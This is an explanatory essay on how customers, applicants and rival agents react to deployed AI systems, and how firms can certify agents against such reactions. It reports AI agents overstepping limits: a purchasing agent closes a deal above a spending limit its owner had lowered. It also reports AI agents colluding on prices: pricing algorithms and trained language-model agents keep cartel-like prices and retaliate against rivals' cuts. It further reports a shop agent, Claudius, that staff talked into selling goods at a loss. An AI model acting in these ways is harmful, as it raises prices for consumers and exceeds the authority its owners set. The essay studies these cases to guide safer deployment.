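The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station markets ended up with two adopters. Assad's first version, from 2020, estimated the increase at 28%. Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) summarizes the version the journal accepted, which used four signs of adoption and classified about 20% of stations as adopters. Their summary reports an increase of almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, while a webinar hosted by the research organization MSI (2024) gave 30%.

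Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew which Swedish stations used which software and when, and so did not have to infer adoption. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed prices much more often after adopting it, but their margins were somewhat lower on average. This need not contradict the German result, because with so few AI stations, hardly any can have competed with one another. The closer German comparison is with markets where only one station adopted, and margins did not rise there either. Friberg also found that algorithms, most of which follow fixed rules in Sweden, responded to price cuts faster than people did.

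A laboratory experiment offers another negative result. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants played five repeated pricing games. Some set their own prices, some could get suggestions from an algorithm, and some could let it set all their prices for a whole game. The experiment produced little evidence that access to the algorithm led to collusion.

### Applicants who know that an AI will judge them

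Job applicants can react faster than gasoline stations because they only have to describe themselves differently. For *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants in total. They told some participants that an AI would assess them and others that a human would. Those who expected an AI presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive.

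In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. On a seven-point scale, those assessed by an AI rated their approach to a task as 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuition, compared with 5.59 and 4.82 for those assessed by a human. In another experiment, participants answered twice, at least four days apart, and the assessor could change in between. Those whose assessor changed from a human to an AI became more analytical, and those with the reverse change became less so. People therefore adjusted about as soon as they read who would assess them.

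The participants had no information about how the AI would score them. Most guessed that an AI gives more weight to analysis than a human does. They were therefore reacting to their beliefs about the AI's decision rule, and two systems with opposite rules would at first have produced the same reaction. Petrova (2026), in *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical when evaluated by artificial intelligence*, describes a further test in which participants first wrote down reasons why an AI might be good at reading feelings. The difference between how they responded to AI and human evaluators then disappeared, and in some cases reversed.

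This result complicates the reaction function, because θ can change before anyone has observed λ, and then change again as people learn what the system actually rewards. Employers often can't avoid this by not mentioning the system, since the European Union and New York City, among others, require them to disclose automated assessment. An AI agent tested on applications that people wrote for human recruiters will receive different applications from its first day.

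The average shift was usually about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is enough to noticeably change how many applicants pass a cutoff. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and an employer sets a cutoff that 20% of applicants pass when they write for a human. If everyone's score rises by 0.26 standard deviations, the figure in the two-stage experiment, 28% pass. More than a quarter of those who pass would have failed if they had written for a human. Petrova reports that the researchers' simulation gave a similar share.

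Most of these measurements are weaker evidence than a record of what applicants do when a job is at stake. Participants usually rated how they would approach a task in an imagined application, and their ratings had no consequences for them. One experiment did offer a real reward, entry to a research pool with financial incentives, and participants again ranked their analytical traits higher when they expected an AI to assess them.

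Goergen and colleagues also advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork and received 278 applications. Freelancers rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for analytical thinking when they expected an AI to assess them and 4.02 when they expected a recruiter. The uncertainty range for this difference almost reaches zero, and the researchers could not guarantee that the site had assigned freelancers at random. The question also asked applicants to convince the AI or the recruiter, which was a strong hint to tailor their answers. The researchers also surveyed 1,421 real applicants whom a recruitment company had not told who was assessing them. The more strongly these applicants suspected an algorithm, the more they reported changing their behavior, but the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for between 1% and 2% of the variation in reported behavior change.

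The researchers also tested whether any of more than a dozen traits, including knowledge of AI, attitudes to it and everyday use of it, predicted who reacts most. Only age made a statistically significant difference, with younger people reacting more, and one such result among so many tests could easily be chance. An employer therefore has little basis for assuming that applicants familiar with AI will behave as they did before.

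When participants heard that an AI would do the first screening and a human would make the final decision, the shift shrank but did not disappear. That arrangement is common, so the full effect may be rarer than the experiments suggest.

### Customers of an AI shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The AI agent, which they called Claudius, managed the stock and set prices, with the goal of avoiding bankruptcy.

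The customers were Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic, they goaded the AI agent into selling products at a substantial loss, especially cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. They had found that they could talk the agent into lowering its prices, which was much more useful to them than finding any one item on sale. The shop lost money over time.

A simulation of this shop would need customers who make that discovery. If the customers instead follow a fixed demand curve, buying more when the price falls, the test can show whether an AI agent restocks in time and charges more than it pays, but not how it deals with someone who asks for a heavy metal cube as a joke and keeps asking for a discount. A tester could add a customer who haggles, but would have to think of the cube, the joke and the excuse for the discount beforehand.

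For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs upgraded the model and gave Claudius an AI superior, Seymour Cash, to set business goals and approve strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. These figures don't show whether customers asked as often as before and were refused more often, or stopped asking. The difference matters to a company because customers who are still asking will find the next weakness sooner.

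The trial is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, because it covered one shop with no comparison group, and several things changed at once between the phases. The customers worked for an AI company, had plenty of time to experiment and found it funny when the shopkeeper failed. Most shops have fewer customers like that, though they do have some who are motivated by money, as in the example of the retailer facing false refund claims. The trial shows that people can find and use such a weakness, but not how many would do so elsewhere.

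### AI agents that deal with one another

When a counterparty is an AI agent, researchers can copy the whole market and change one thing, which nobody can do with a gasoline station. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, did this to find out how AI agents respond when a rival cuts its price.

Two AI agents repeatedly set prices for competing firms, and customers gradually move to the cheaper one. At some point, the researchers copy the market, including the random numbers the agents will use, and force one agent in the copy to cut its price. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy but still charges 1.81 in the original, the cut caused the difference, and the rival's response is 1.00 per unit of the cut. An agent that only maximizes its current profit would also lower its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit of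 the cut. A larger response can punish the cut, and it keeps prices high if it makes the cut unprofitable.

Tran and Yu trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they lead to higher rewards. They varied the rival it trained against. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore its rival's price. When it trained against a program that always copied the model's last price (tit-for-tat), it learned to keep prices high, since the program would copy any cut. When it trained against a program that often undercut the monopoly price by 10% to 25%, it learned to match the cuts.

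The researchers then paired the second and third versions with copies of themselves. Both pairs charged about twice their costs in nearly every period and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But the version trained against tit-for-tat did not respond to a 10% price cut, so the cut raised profit by 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. The version trained against the undercutting program matched the cut in full, and the cut lowered profit by 0.18 on the same measure.

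Nobody could have used logs of prices and profits to tell these pairs apart, because neither log included a price cut. But a new competitor that entered with a 10% discount would do well against one pair and badly against the other. The trucking company that ignores the future and the one that looks ahead posed the same problem.

The response was also inconsistent across training runs. Tran and Yu repeated the training against the undercutting program nine times with different random numbers. Only four of the resulting pairs made a 10% cut unprofitable while keeping prices high, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

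A price war would have deterred the undercutting program and been more profitable than matching its cuts. But the AI agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut, too rarely to learn from it. The researchers then replaced one response in ten with a price war during training. In all four runs, the AI agent learned to start price wars by itself, in 30% to 58% of its responses.

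This did not carry over reliably to a new opponent. Paired with their own copies, these AI agents settled near twice their costs, a price that the undercutting program never charges. In three of the four runs, they matched a 10% cut from that price once and then stopped retaliating instead of starting a price war, so the cut was profitable. They still fought price wars in situations like those where the researchers had forced them in training, such as a cut from the monopoly price. Someone who had watched only the training would have wrongly expected a price war after the 10% cut too. An AI agent's behavior against one set of rivals is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in situations those rivals never create.

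Most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested without further training did not punish rivals. In a simulated financial market, they ran 24 tests in which AI agents could see each other's orders, and none showed a significant response to a rival's more aggressive trading. Weak tests alone do not explain this, because agents instructed to punish responded several times as strongly as the minimum a typical test could detect. In the pricing game, one of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did punish. It matched a 10% price cut in the next period, but reached prices typical of a cartel in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation in their notes but never carried them out.

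The trained models were small, the markets were simple, and each forced price cut lasted one period. Larger models, or AI agents that can negotiate with each other for longer, may well react more. The results are most useful as a warning against the common shortcuts of inferring a reaction from high prices or from what an AI agent writes.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, studied a market in which everyone's choice depends on what everyone else is expected to do. Each of 50 AI agents based on GPT-5 had to decide whether to join something at a given price. The benefit to an AI agent was

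own value + β × number of others who join − price

where β measures how much each gains from the others' company. The own values ran from 0 to 49. For each price, economic theory gives a number of participants that comes true if everyone expects it. If the AI agents had rational expectations, they would all have predicted that number.

The AI agents predicted too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices, so their expectations responded to price less than the theory implies. When they had no record of earlier rounds, their typical error was 6.7 participants with β at 0.25 and 14.0 with β at 0.75. An economist who assumed rational expectations, as Lucas did, would have badly mispredicted the reaction to a new price, especially where the AI agents depended more on one another.

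The order in which they saw past prices also mattered. When the price moved steadily in one direction, a longer record cut the typical error to between 2.2 and 2.5 participants with the weaker dependence, and to a little over 5 with the stronger. When the price jumped back and forth while approaching a middle value, the error with the stronger dependence was still 13.9 with the longest record. So the same 50 AI agents would react differently to the same prices in a different order. The experiment had no human players for comparison, and its main results come from a single model, so it provides little evidence of how well people would have done.

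### What goes with a strong or quick reaction

Trivedi and colleagues expect people and institutions to adapt over weeks, months or years, and AI systems within days. The measurements don't fit this ordering well. Job applicants changed their self-descriptions immediately, while pricing software needed about a year to raise margins. It seems to matter more whether a counterparty can already make the change or must first learn how. Applicants can call themselves analytical without learning anything, and software that already follows its rivals' prices can match a cut within minutes. But the German stations took a long time to learn to keep prices high together, and Tran and Yu's small models never found the price war without help.

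People also need to know that an algorithm is in use before they can react to it quickly. Applicants reacted at once because someone told them about the AI. Gasoline stations that still priced by hand could see every price their rival charged but probably did not know that software was setting it, and their own prices did not measurably change. Disclosure therefore speeds up the reaction, but it does not always give people an accurate view of the system.

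A third feature of the shop is that employees lost nothing by trying. One who was refused a discount could reword the request and ask again. A station that tries a higher price loses customers until its rival follows. When attempts are free and a success is easy to repeat, a few curious people can find a weakness that everyone else can use. Trading algorithms face rivals that look for such weaknesses all day, though each attempt costs those rivals money.

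The strongest measured effect came from markets in which both sides had software that could adapt to the other. An early adopter will see the result for one adopter, which is a poor guide to what happens when both sides have such software. The effect's eventual size is unknown even for Germany, because the data end in December 2018, about 18 months after the main wave of adoption, when the estimated margins were still rising.

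## Modeling the reaction before deployment

A company that waits until after deployment to measure how its counterparties react to its AI agent may find out too late that it should not have deployed the agent. Lucas and Sargent's remedy would let the company calculate the reaction in advance from estimates of what the counterparties want and what it costs them to change their behavior.

The retailer with the $40 refunds doesn't know how many customers would file a false claim for an expected gain of $40 but not for $20. The clerks' records show only that 2% of customers file one when the expected gain is $20.

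The retailer could find out with a trial. Suppose it tells some randomly chosen customers that it checks half of all claims and tells others that it checks 30%. A check always exposes a false claim, so the approval rates for false claims are 0.5 and 0.7, and the expected gains are $20 and $28. The retailer audits the unchecked claims afterward and finds that 2.0% of customers filed false claims at the lower approval rate and 2.8% at the higher one. For each extra dollar of expected gain, another 0.1% of customers file false claims. At $40 the retailer should expect 4.0% of customers to file them, and it would lose $1.60 per customer, which exceeds the $1 limit. The same method recovered the solar firm's parameters from two regimes, but here the retailer creates the second regime itself.

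A trial with 10,000 customers at each rate would be large enough. Chance could put the forecast anywhere from about 3.1% to 4.9%, because errors grow when a line extends beyond the data. But even 3.1% would cost $1.24 per customer, so the retailer would still get the right answer about its limit. Customers need to believe the announcement and have time to act on it.

A retailer that assumed evenly spread thresholds could have calculated the 4.0% from the clerks' records alone, by doubling the 2%. The trial tests that assumption, but only up to $28.

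Suppose a gang can file false claims through stolen accounts at a cost of $30 each. It would lose money at a gain of $20 or $28, so it files no claims during the trial. At a gain of $40, it makes $10 per claim. If it files 30,000 claims against a retailer with a million customers, the loss is $2.80 per customer instead of $1.60. Filing would already be profitable at an approval rate of 76%, where the straight line predicts a loss of $0.92. A larger trial at the same two rates would estimate the line more precisely but still wouldn't detect the gang, so the retailer would learn more by finding out what a stolen account costs.

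### Paying people to change how they use their phones

Many Kenyans borrow through apps that decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. This gives people a reason to use their phones differently. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

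The researchers built an app of this kind and ran it with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi in 2019 and early 2020. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as how many calls a person made and when. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app inferred about them, for example whether they had a high income.

The researchers began by measuring how hard each behavior is to change. In some weeks a participant got no reward for any particular behavior, which showed how that person normally used the phone. In other weeks the app offered a random amount for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Sometimes the amount was negative, and the app deducted money for each call or text. Because the amounts were random, people's usual habits could not explain why those with larger rewards changed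 their behavior more.

The model assumes that the cost of changing a behavior grows with the square of the change. A few extra texts are easy to send, but a hundred are a nuisance. If a participant earns β cents per action and makes Δ more actions than usual, the net gain is

β Δ − ½ c Δ²

This is largest when Δ = β/c. The structural parameter c is large for behaviors that are hard to change. The last column of the table applies this formula to a reward of one cent.

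| Behavior | Estimated c | Extra actions per week at 1 cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The order makes sense, since anyone can send more texts but getting more people to write takes some persuasion. Participants' responses were also roughly proportional to the reward, as the formula implies, although they seemed to respond less to deductions.

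The researchers also estimated that people differ in gaming ability, with someone at the 90th percentile finding it twice as easy to change a given behavior as someone at the 10th. These differences between people cause most of the loss in accuracy. If a rule pays one cent per text and everyone sends 29 more, every score is 29 cents too high, and the lender can subtract 29 cents from each. If half the people send 14 more and the other half send 44 more, subtracting 29 cents leaves every score wrong by 15 cents, because the number of texts now partly reflects how good each person is at gaming the rule.

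### Fitting a rule to the behavior it will cause

A standard linear rule scores people as α + βx, where x is their recorded behavior. It uses the α and β that minimize the average of

( y − α − β x )²

where y is what the decision-maker would ideally pay. Björkegren and colleagues instead minimize the average of

( y − α − β ( x + g β ) )²

where g is how far a person's behavior moves per unit of reward. The weight β appears twice, because it determines the score and also changes the behavior that the score uses. The second formula therefore has the reaction function built into it.

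A simple case shows what this does. Suppose x reveals y exactly as long as nobody gets paid for it, and that x has a variance of 1 across people. Let g also have a variance of 1 and be unrelated to x. Once α has removed the average shift, the average squared error in use is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The standard method gives β = 1, with an error of 0 on the old records and 1 in use. The best choice is β = 0.59, with an error of 0.17 on the old records and 0.29 in use. A company that picked its rule by the error on the old records would therefore choose β = 1 over the better rule.

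Many companies keep their rules secret and retrain them when behavior shifts. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with parameters that make gaming very harmful. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 in use. Retraining on the new behavior cut the error to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200. After a thousand rounds, retraining still alternated between bad rules that each fit their training data well. The robust rule had an error of about 7 both in training and in use. With the costs they estimated in Kenya, retraining worked much better. It came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse again.

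### Secret and published rules in Kenya

In the last weeks of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they had, for instance, a high income. Some faced a standard rule and others a robust one. The standard rules came from LASSO, a common form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. Every rule used at most three behaviors so that people could read it on a small screen.

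The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made, deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and paid 0.07 cents for each text received. The robust rule paid slightly less for calls and deducted only 0.11 cents for texts sent. It replaced incoming texts with texts sent or received in the evening, which are somewhat harder to change.

Half of the comparison concerned whether participants could see the formula. Some knew only what the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical gap between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid them, across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

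| What participants saw | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Only the goal | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The goal and the formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Replacing the secret standard rule with a published robust one increased the error by 9.3%. The robust rule loses 11% compared with its own secret version, but 9.3% is the relevant figure for a lender that now uses a secret standard rule and has to start explaining its decisions.

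These percentages differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), by the same researchers, gave 23% and about 8%, and their *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) gave 17% and 6%. The fieldwork had ended before any of the three versions appeared, so the changes must come from the analysis. In every version, the robust rule avoids more than half of the loss. The latest estimate of this reduction is 59%, with a standard error of about 19 points, so its size remains quite uncertain. For income alone, the advantage of the published robust rule could easily be due to chance.

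The app was also not very good at guessing even without gaming. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income or in scores on a reasoning test, so most of the error in the table did not come from gaming. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) acknowledge in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they favored characteristics for which the two methods produced clearly different rules. That is sensible for a stress test, but the robust method's advantage may be smaller in an ordinary application.

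The model was much better at choosing between rules than at predicting how badly each would do. For the published robust rules, it predicted an error of $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. For the published standard rules, it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. A lender that relied on the model would have picked the better rule but overestimated the harm from gaming the standard one almost fivefold. The retailer needs to know whether its loss will exceed $1, and a model that ranks rules correctly may still be too inaccurate to predict this.

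Participants who saw only the goal had to guess what the app rewarded, and they often guessed wrong. Across all the rules, 61% of the estimated changes in their behavior went against the direction the rule rewarded. Among participants who saw the formula, 75% went in the rewarded direction. While the rules were secret, people's past behavior was a better guide than the model of gaming to which rules would do well. The cost estimates became useful only once people knew the formula.

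The experiment is also weak evidence about determined fraud. Each participant had a week and could earn about $10, while the man with the SIM cards had several months and made $30,000. Neither he nor the gang with the stolen accounts would have appeared in data collected by offering small rewards to ordinary users.

Few companies will run an experiment of this size before every deployment, so Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method. They described rewards to 171 people, mostly online survey workers, and asked how much a typical Kenyan would change each behavior. The difficulty implied by their guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the difficulty estimated from the experiment. In simulations, a rule for income that used the guesses captured about four-fifths of the robust rule's advantage, but a rule for the reasoning test captured none. Rough estimates can evidently be enough to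 steer a rule away from the behaviors that are easiest to fake.

### Too much rationality

The Kenyan participants needed a formula and a calculator to respond in roughly the right direction. Most earlier research on strategic classification, which studies algorithms that accept or reject people who can alter their data, had assumed that everyone knows the rule exactly and responds perfectly. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) traced this assumption to the microfounded models that followed Lucas's critique, and argued that it leads to bad predictions and bad rules.

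If a lender accepts everyone with a credit score of at least 620, a perfectly informed applicant will either raise the score to exactly 620 or leave it alone, since a smaller increase achieves nothing and a larger one is wasted. Many applicants would then score exactly 620, and none would score just below it. Data from 2003, when 620 was a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, show neither pattern. Yelp restaurant ratings also don't bunch at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star, even though an extra half star brings in customers.

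In New York, scores on high school exit exams used to cluster just above the pass marks because teachers raised scores that fell just short. The teachers knew the cutoff and controlled the result, which is the situation the theory describes. After grading reforms in 2012 largely stopped the practice, the cluster disappeared, and students' own efforts did not recreate it.

The smooth distribution is hard to reconcile with a large number of applicants responding perfectly to a single known cutoff. But it doesn't prove that people respond imperfectly, because it would look the same if hardly anyone responded at all. Jagadeesan and colleagues also note that lenders may use different cutoffs and look at more than the score.

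A lender that assumes perfect responses will also tend to set its cutoff too high. Suppose applicants whose scores would naturally be 620 or more are good risks, and that everyone is willing to raise their score by up to 40 points to get a loan. If all of them respond perfectly, the lender should move the cutoff to 660, because all the good risks and no one else will reach it. Those who started between 620 and 660 then have to spend time and money to get a loan they already deserved. If some of them don't know how to raise their scores, the lender will turn away good customers. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, within a broad class of models, assuming perfect responses leads to the rule that places the greatest burden on qualified people.

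Assuming that everyone reacts to a rule also misrepresents how stable retraining is. In the standard theory, a rule can remain the best one after everybody has adapted to it, so retraining would leave it unchanged. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed that no such rule exists if a randomly chosen fraction of people, however small, doesn't react.

An alternative is to assume that each person responds to the true cutoff plus a random error, so that one applicant aims for 610 and another for 635. Applicants then no longer cluster at 620, and the best cutoff becomes less strict. The lender has to estimate both how large people's errors are and how hard it is for them to change their scores.

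The Kenyan results support the point that differences between people matter. When Björkegren and colleagues removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it ranked the published rules no better than a model that assumes nobody reacts. But their rules paid people for each action and had no cutoff, so the experiment can't show how people aim for a cutoff.

### Lending records from before and after

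A lender can also try to make people's responses easier to predict. In Vo and colleagues' method, the bank gives rejected applicants a list of suggested changes, with the chance of approval after each one. They argue that applicants misjudge their options when told only how much weight the bank gives to income or debt, and that stating the chances leaves less room for error. They accept that some applicants will still do something that isn't on the list.

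Each choice from the list puts limits on how much that applicant minds making changes. An applicant weighs the chance of approval against α × d, where d is the general difficulty of a change and α is how much this person minds it. Suppose someone with a 20% chance of approval can pay off $1,000 of debt to raise it to 50%, or $3,000 to raise it to 70%, and that d is 1 for the first change and 3 for the second. If the applicant pays off $1,000, α must be below 0.3, because otherwise doing nothing would have been better. It must also be above 0.1, or the applicant would have paid off $3,000.

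The bank can now consider a rule that offers a 40% chance after paying off $1,000 and 80% after $3,000. This applicant will pay off $3,000 if α is below 0.2 and do nothing if it is higher. The bank can't tell which from one choice, so it has to combine data from many applicants and assume a shape for the distribution of α. Vo and colleagues assume that the logarithm of α follows a bell curve whose center depends on the applicant's original data.

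This works only if the bank sees applicants' records before they adapt. If it publishes its rule, people will pay off debts before they apply, and the bank can't tell them from people who never had any. It therefore has to withhold its advice until after the first application. That becomes harder once rejected applicants start telling their friends what the bank recommended.

The bank also has to know d, which is the same for everyone in the model. It has to assume that a customer who has just paid off a debt will repay the new loan as reliably as one with the same record who never had the debt. This is a strong assumption, because some applicants may have paid off the debt with money borrowed from relatives.

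Even in a test with data on German borrowers, the applicants were simulated. In another simulation, Vo and colleagues included 1,000 applicants who might ignore the list and choose a change at random. The resulting error shrank as the sample grew, but they kept the number of such applicants at 1,000 while adding others who behaved as the model assumes. A real bank that doubles its sample will probably also double the number of people who ignore its advice.

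### Language models in place of customers

All of these methods require a separate model for each setting. A language model could save that work. The retailer could describe its new refund rule in plain words and ask the model to answer as thousands of different customers. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, suggest that such simulated people are less susceptible to the Lucas critique, "if at all." Older simulations produce behavior by fixed procedures, whereas a language model can read a new policy, reason about its implications and adapt its answers.

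Manning and Horton don't think this ability is enough by itself. They illustrate the problem with the dictator game, in which a person receives some money and decides how much to give to someone else. Suppose people with $20 give between $6 and $9. A language model told to pick a random number from 6 to 9 will match them perfectly but be useless when the amount is $5. An instruction to be self-interested but fair might work for both amounts. The random-number instruction is like a reduced-form relation, and more data from the $20 game would never reveal its flaw. Manning and Horton therefore fit their instructions to one game and check them on different ones.

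Manning and Horton started with a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton told copies of GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then found the mixture of copies that best fit a set of fewer than 200 human answers. Other instructions, such as giving the model a Myers-Briggs personality type, sometimes matched human answers in one version of the game but failed on others.

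For the main test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new games by varying the choices, the bonuses and the way players received money. Some games rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people play one each. Their simulated players, built months before the games existed, gave 1.54 times as much probability to what people did as the same language model without special instructions. The simulated players also beat game theory's equilibrium predictions by a factor of 1.38 and an established model of limited reasoning by a factor of 1.48.

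This is an impressive result on a harder test than most economic models have faced. Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the result should hold on average for the whole set they were drawn from. It shows that language models can help predict behavior under untried rules, but it does not show that they escape the Lucas critique.

The language model already understood the new rules without special instructions, but it predicted people better after Manning and Horton added a theory and a mixture of reasoning depths estimated from human data. That mixture, like any other parameter, may change with the rule. For example, people might think harder when more money is at stake.

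The test also covered only people's initial play. The Lucas critique is mostly about what people do once they have had time to learn a rule, and the German gasoline stations took about a year to do so. A model that predicts customers' first response to a refund bot could still fail to predict what they do after reading about the bot online.

Reasoning about a new rule doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the response. In the market that Liu and colleagues studied, AI agents running on GPT-5 misjudged how many others would join at a given price. Several of the models that Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars but never started one. These systems were acting for themselves rather than imitating people, so the comparison is imperfect. But the 171 people in the Kenyan survey were predicting human behavior, and their estimates of the costs were still rough even though they reasoned well about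 the rewards. One of them, for example, pointed out that a participant could phone a friend and leave the line open all day.

Manning and Horton write that no statistical procedure can guarantee accurate predictions in arbitrary new settings without a correct causal model, and that their own guarantee covers only a family of settings chosen in advance. The retailer could do something similar by listing the refund rules it might adopt, announcing a random selection of them to different customers, and comparing the simulated answers with the real ones. If the list stopped at an approval rate of 0.7, the guarantee would not cover rates beyond that.

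A language model may still be a useful addition to the trial. If the retailer asks it who would profit from a rule that approves everything, the answer could well include gangs with stolen accounts, which cannot be identified by drawing a straight line through 2.0% and 2.8%. The retailer would then have to find out for itself that such an account costs $30.

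## What a certificate should state and when it should lapse

Suppose a stolen account costs a gang $30 and a successful false claim pays $40. The gang profits only if more than three in four false claims succeed. The retailer therefore drops its plan to pay every claim, and instead has its AI agent check a random 30% of claims and pay the rest immediately. A false claim is then worth $28 on average, so the gang has no reason to file one.

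The retailer runs a new trial, telling three randomly chosen groups of customers that it checks 50%, 40% and 30% of claims. In the 50% group, 2.0% of customers make false claims, and in the 40% group, 2.4% do. Before looking at the 30% group's claims, the retailer extends a straight line through these two figures and writes down a forecast of 2.8%. The actual figure is 2.9%, so false claims should cost 0.029 × 0.7 × $40, or $0.81 per customer.

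That is under the $1 limit, but the $0.81 alone would not help a manager who has to decide next year whether the AI agent is still safe to use. A more useful certificate would contain something like this:

| Entry | In the retailer's case |
|---|---|
| Decision rule | Check a random 30% of claims, pay the others at once, never pay more than $40 |
| Scale | All claims from one million customers |
| What customers know | The retailer has announced the 30% |
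| Assumed reaction | Each extra dollar of expected gain leads another 0.1% of customers to file a false claim |
| Evidence for it | Three-month trial with announced checking rates of 50% and 40%, 10,000 customers each |
| Held-out result | At a checking rate of 30%, forecast 2.8%, observed 2.9% |
| Guarantee | Loss below $1 per customer as long as no more than 3.5% file false claims |
| Ends when | The retailer checks fewer than 30% of claims or pays more than $40; false claims pass 3.5%; stolen accounts cost less than $28; software that files claims for customers becomes common; 12 months pass |

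The retailer could certify a range of decision rules instead of one. Its trial covers checking rates from 30% to 50%, so it could change the rate within that range in a busy season without new evidence, but a rate of 20% would need another trial. Replacing the AI agent's language model also changes the rule if the agent then pays different claims. The retailer can check this by running both models on the same claims.

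Some certificates also need to state the range of counterparty behavior they cover. Tran and Yu repeated their test with four sizes of price cut on AI agents that had learned to match a rival's cuts. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable for the rival, while cuts of 20% lost it money. A certificate saying that these AI agents deter undercutting would be misleading unless it gave the size of the cut.

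Two of the events in the last row could happen without any change to the AI agent. If the price of a stolen account falls to $25, the gang makes $3 per claim. If new software saves every customer $10 worth of effort, a gain of $28 attracts false claims from 3.8% of customers, as many as a gain of $38 did before, and the loss rises to $1.06. The trial can't be used to predict either event, because both change the costs it measured.

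The AI agent also has to stop when its certificate lapses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, gives the example of a purchasing AI agent that may spend up to $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a long negotiation, but the AI agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The retailer's AI agent should confirm that its certificate is in force before each payment. If it isn't, clerks have to take over, so the retailer can't dismiss them all.

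### What three kinds of guarantee cost

The easiest guarantee to produce is one that holds only if nobody reacts. Log replay can provide it and takes only some computing time. This guarantee is good enough when counterparties can't react or won't suspect that anything has changed.

A guarantee can instead allow reactions within a stated bound, as the certificate above does with its 3.5%. If a false claim succeeds with probability p, the loss stays within $1 as long as at most 1/(40p) of customers file one.

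| Share of false claims paid | Most customers who can file within the $1 limit | Forecast from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 70% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| 79% | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

A more lenient AI agent attracts more false claims and can tolerate fewer, and both effects shrink the margin. The retailer has to pay for the trial and the checks to get its margin. At 1.2 cents of staff time per percentage point, as in the earlier example, checking 30% of claims costs $0.36 more per customer than checking none. The checks are worth it here even without the limit, because they cut the expected loss from $1.60 to $0.81.

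A daily cap on refunds holds whatever customers do. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits of this kind on how often AI agents act and how much they spend, but note that the thresholds are difficult to choose, as the refund example shows. With a million customers, allowing a loss of $1 per customer a year leaves room for 68 false claims a day. If customers also file 274 genuine claims a day, a cap of 342 refunds would cover both. But the AI agent can't tell which of the unchecked claims are false, and people who file false claims may file them earlier in the day. If they take every place under the cap, the retailer loses $5 per customer a year.

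To guarantee $1 against any behavior, the retailer would have to cap the AI agent at 68 refunds a day in total. Clerks would then handle at least three quarters of the genuine claims, which would eliminate most of the savings. A gang could also use up the cap each morning, so honest customers would have to wait for a clerk, although the cap would still limit the retailer's losses on the AI agent's refunds.

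Caps are still useful against a sudden disaster. If a gang finds a weakness, a cap of 500 refunds a day limits the AI agent's payouts that day to $20,000 and gives the retailer until the next morning to notice.

Some games allow a much better guarantee of this kind. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player wins whatever the other loses, each player has a strategy that secures a certain average result against every possible opponent, even one who knows the strategy. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published such a strategy, very nearly exact, for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They calculated that the best possible reply to their program would win only about a thousandth of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets that players have to make before seeing their cards.) With a big blind of $10, the program loses at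 most about a cent per hand on average.

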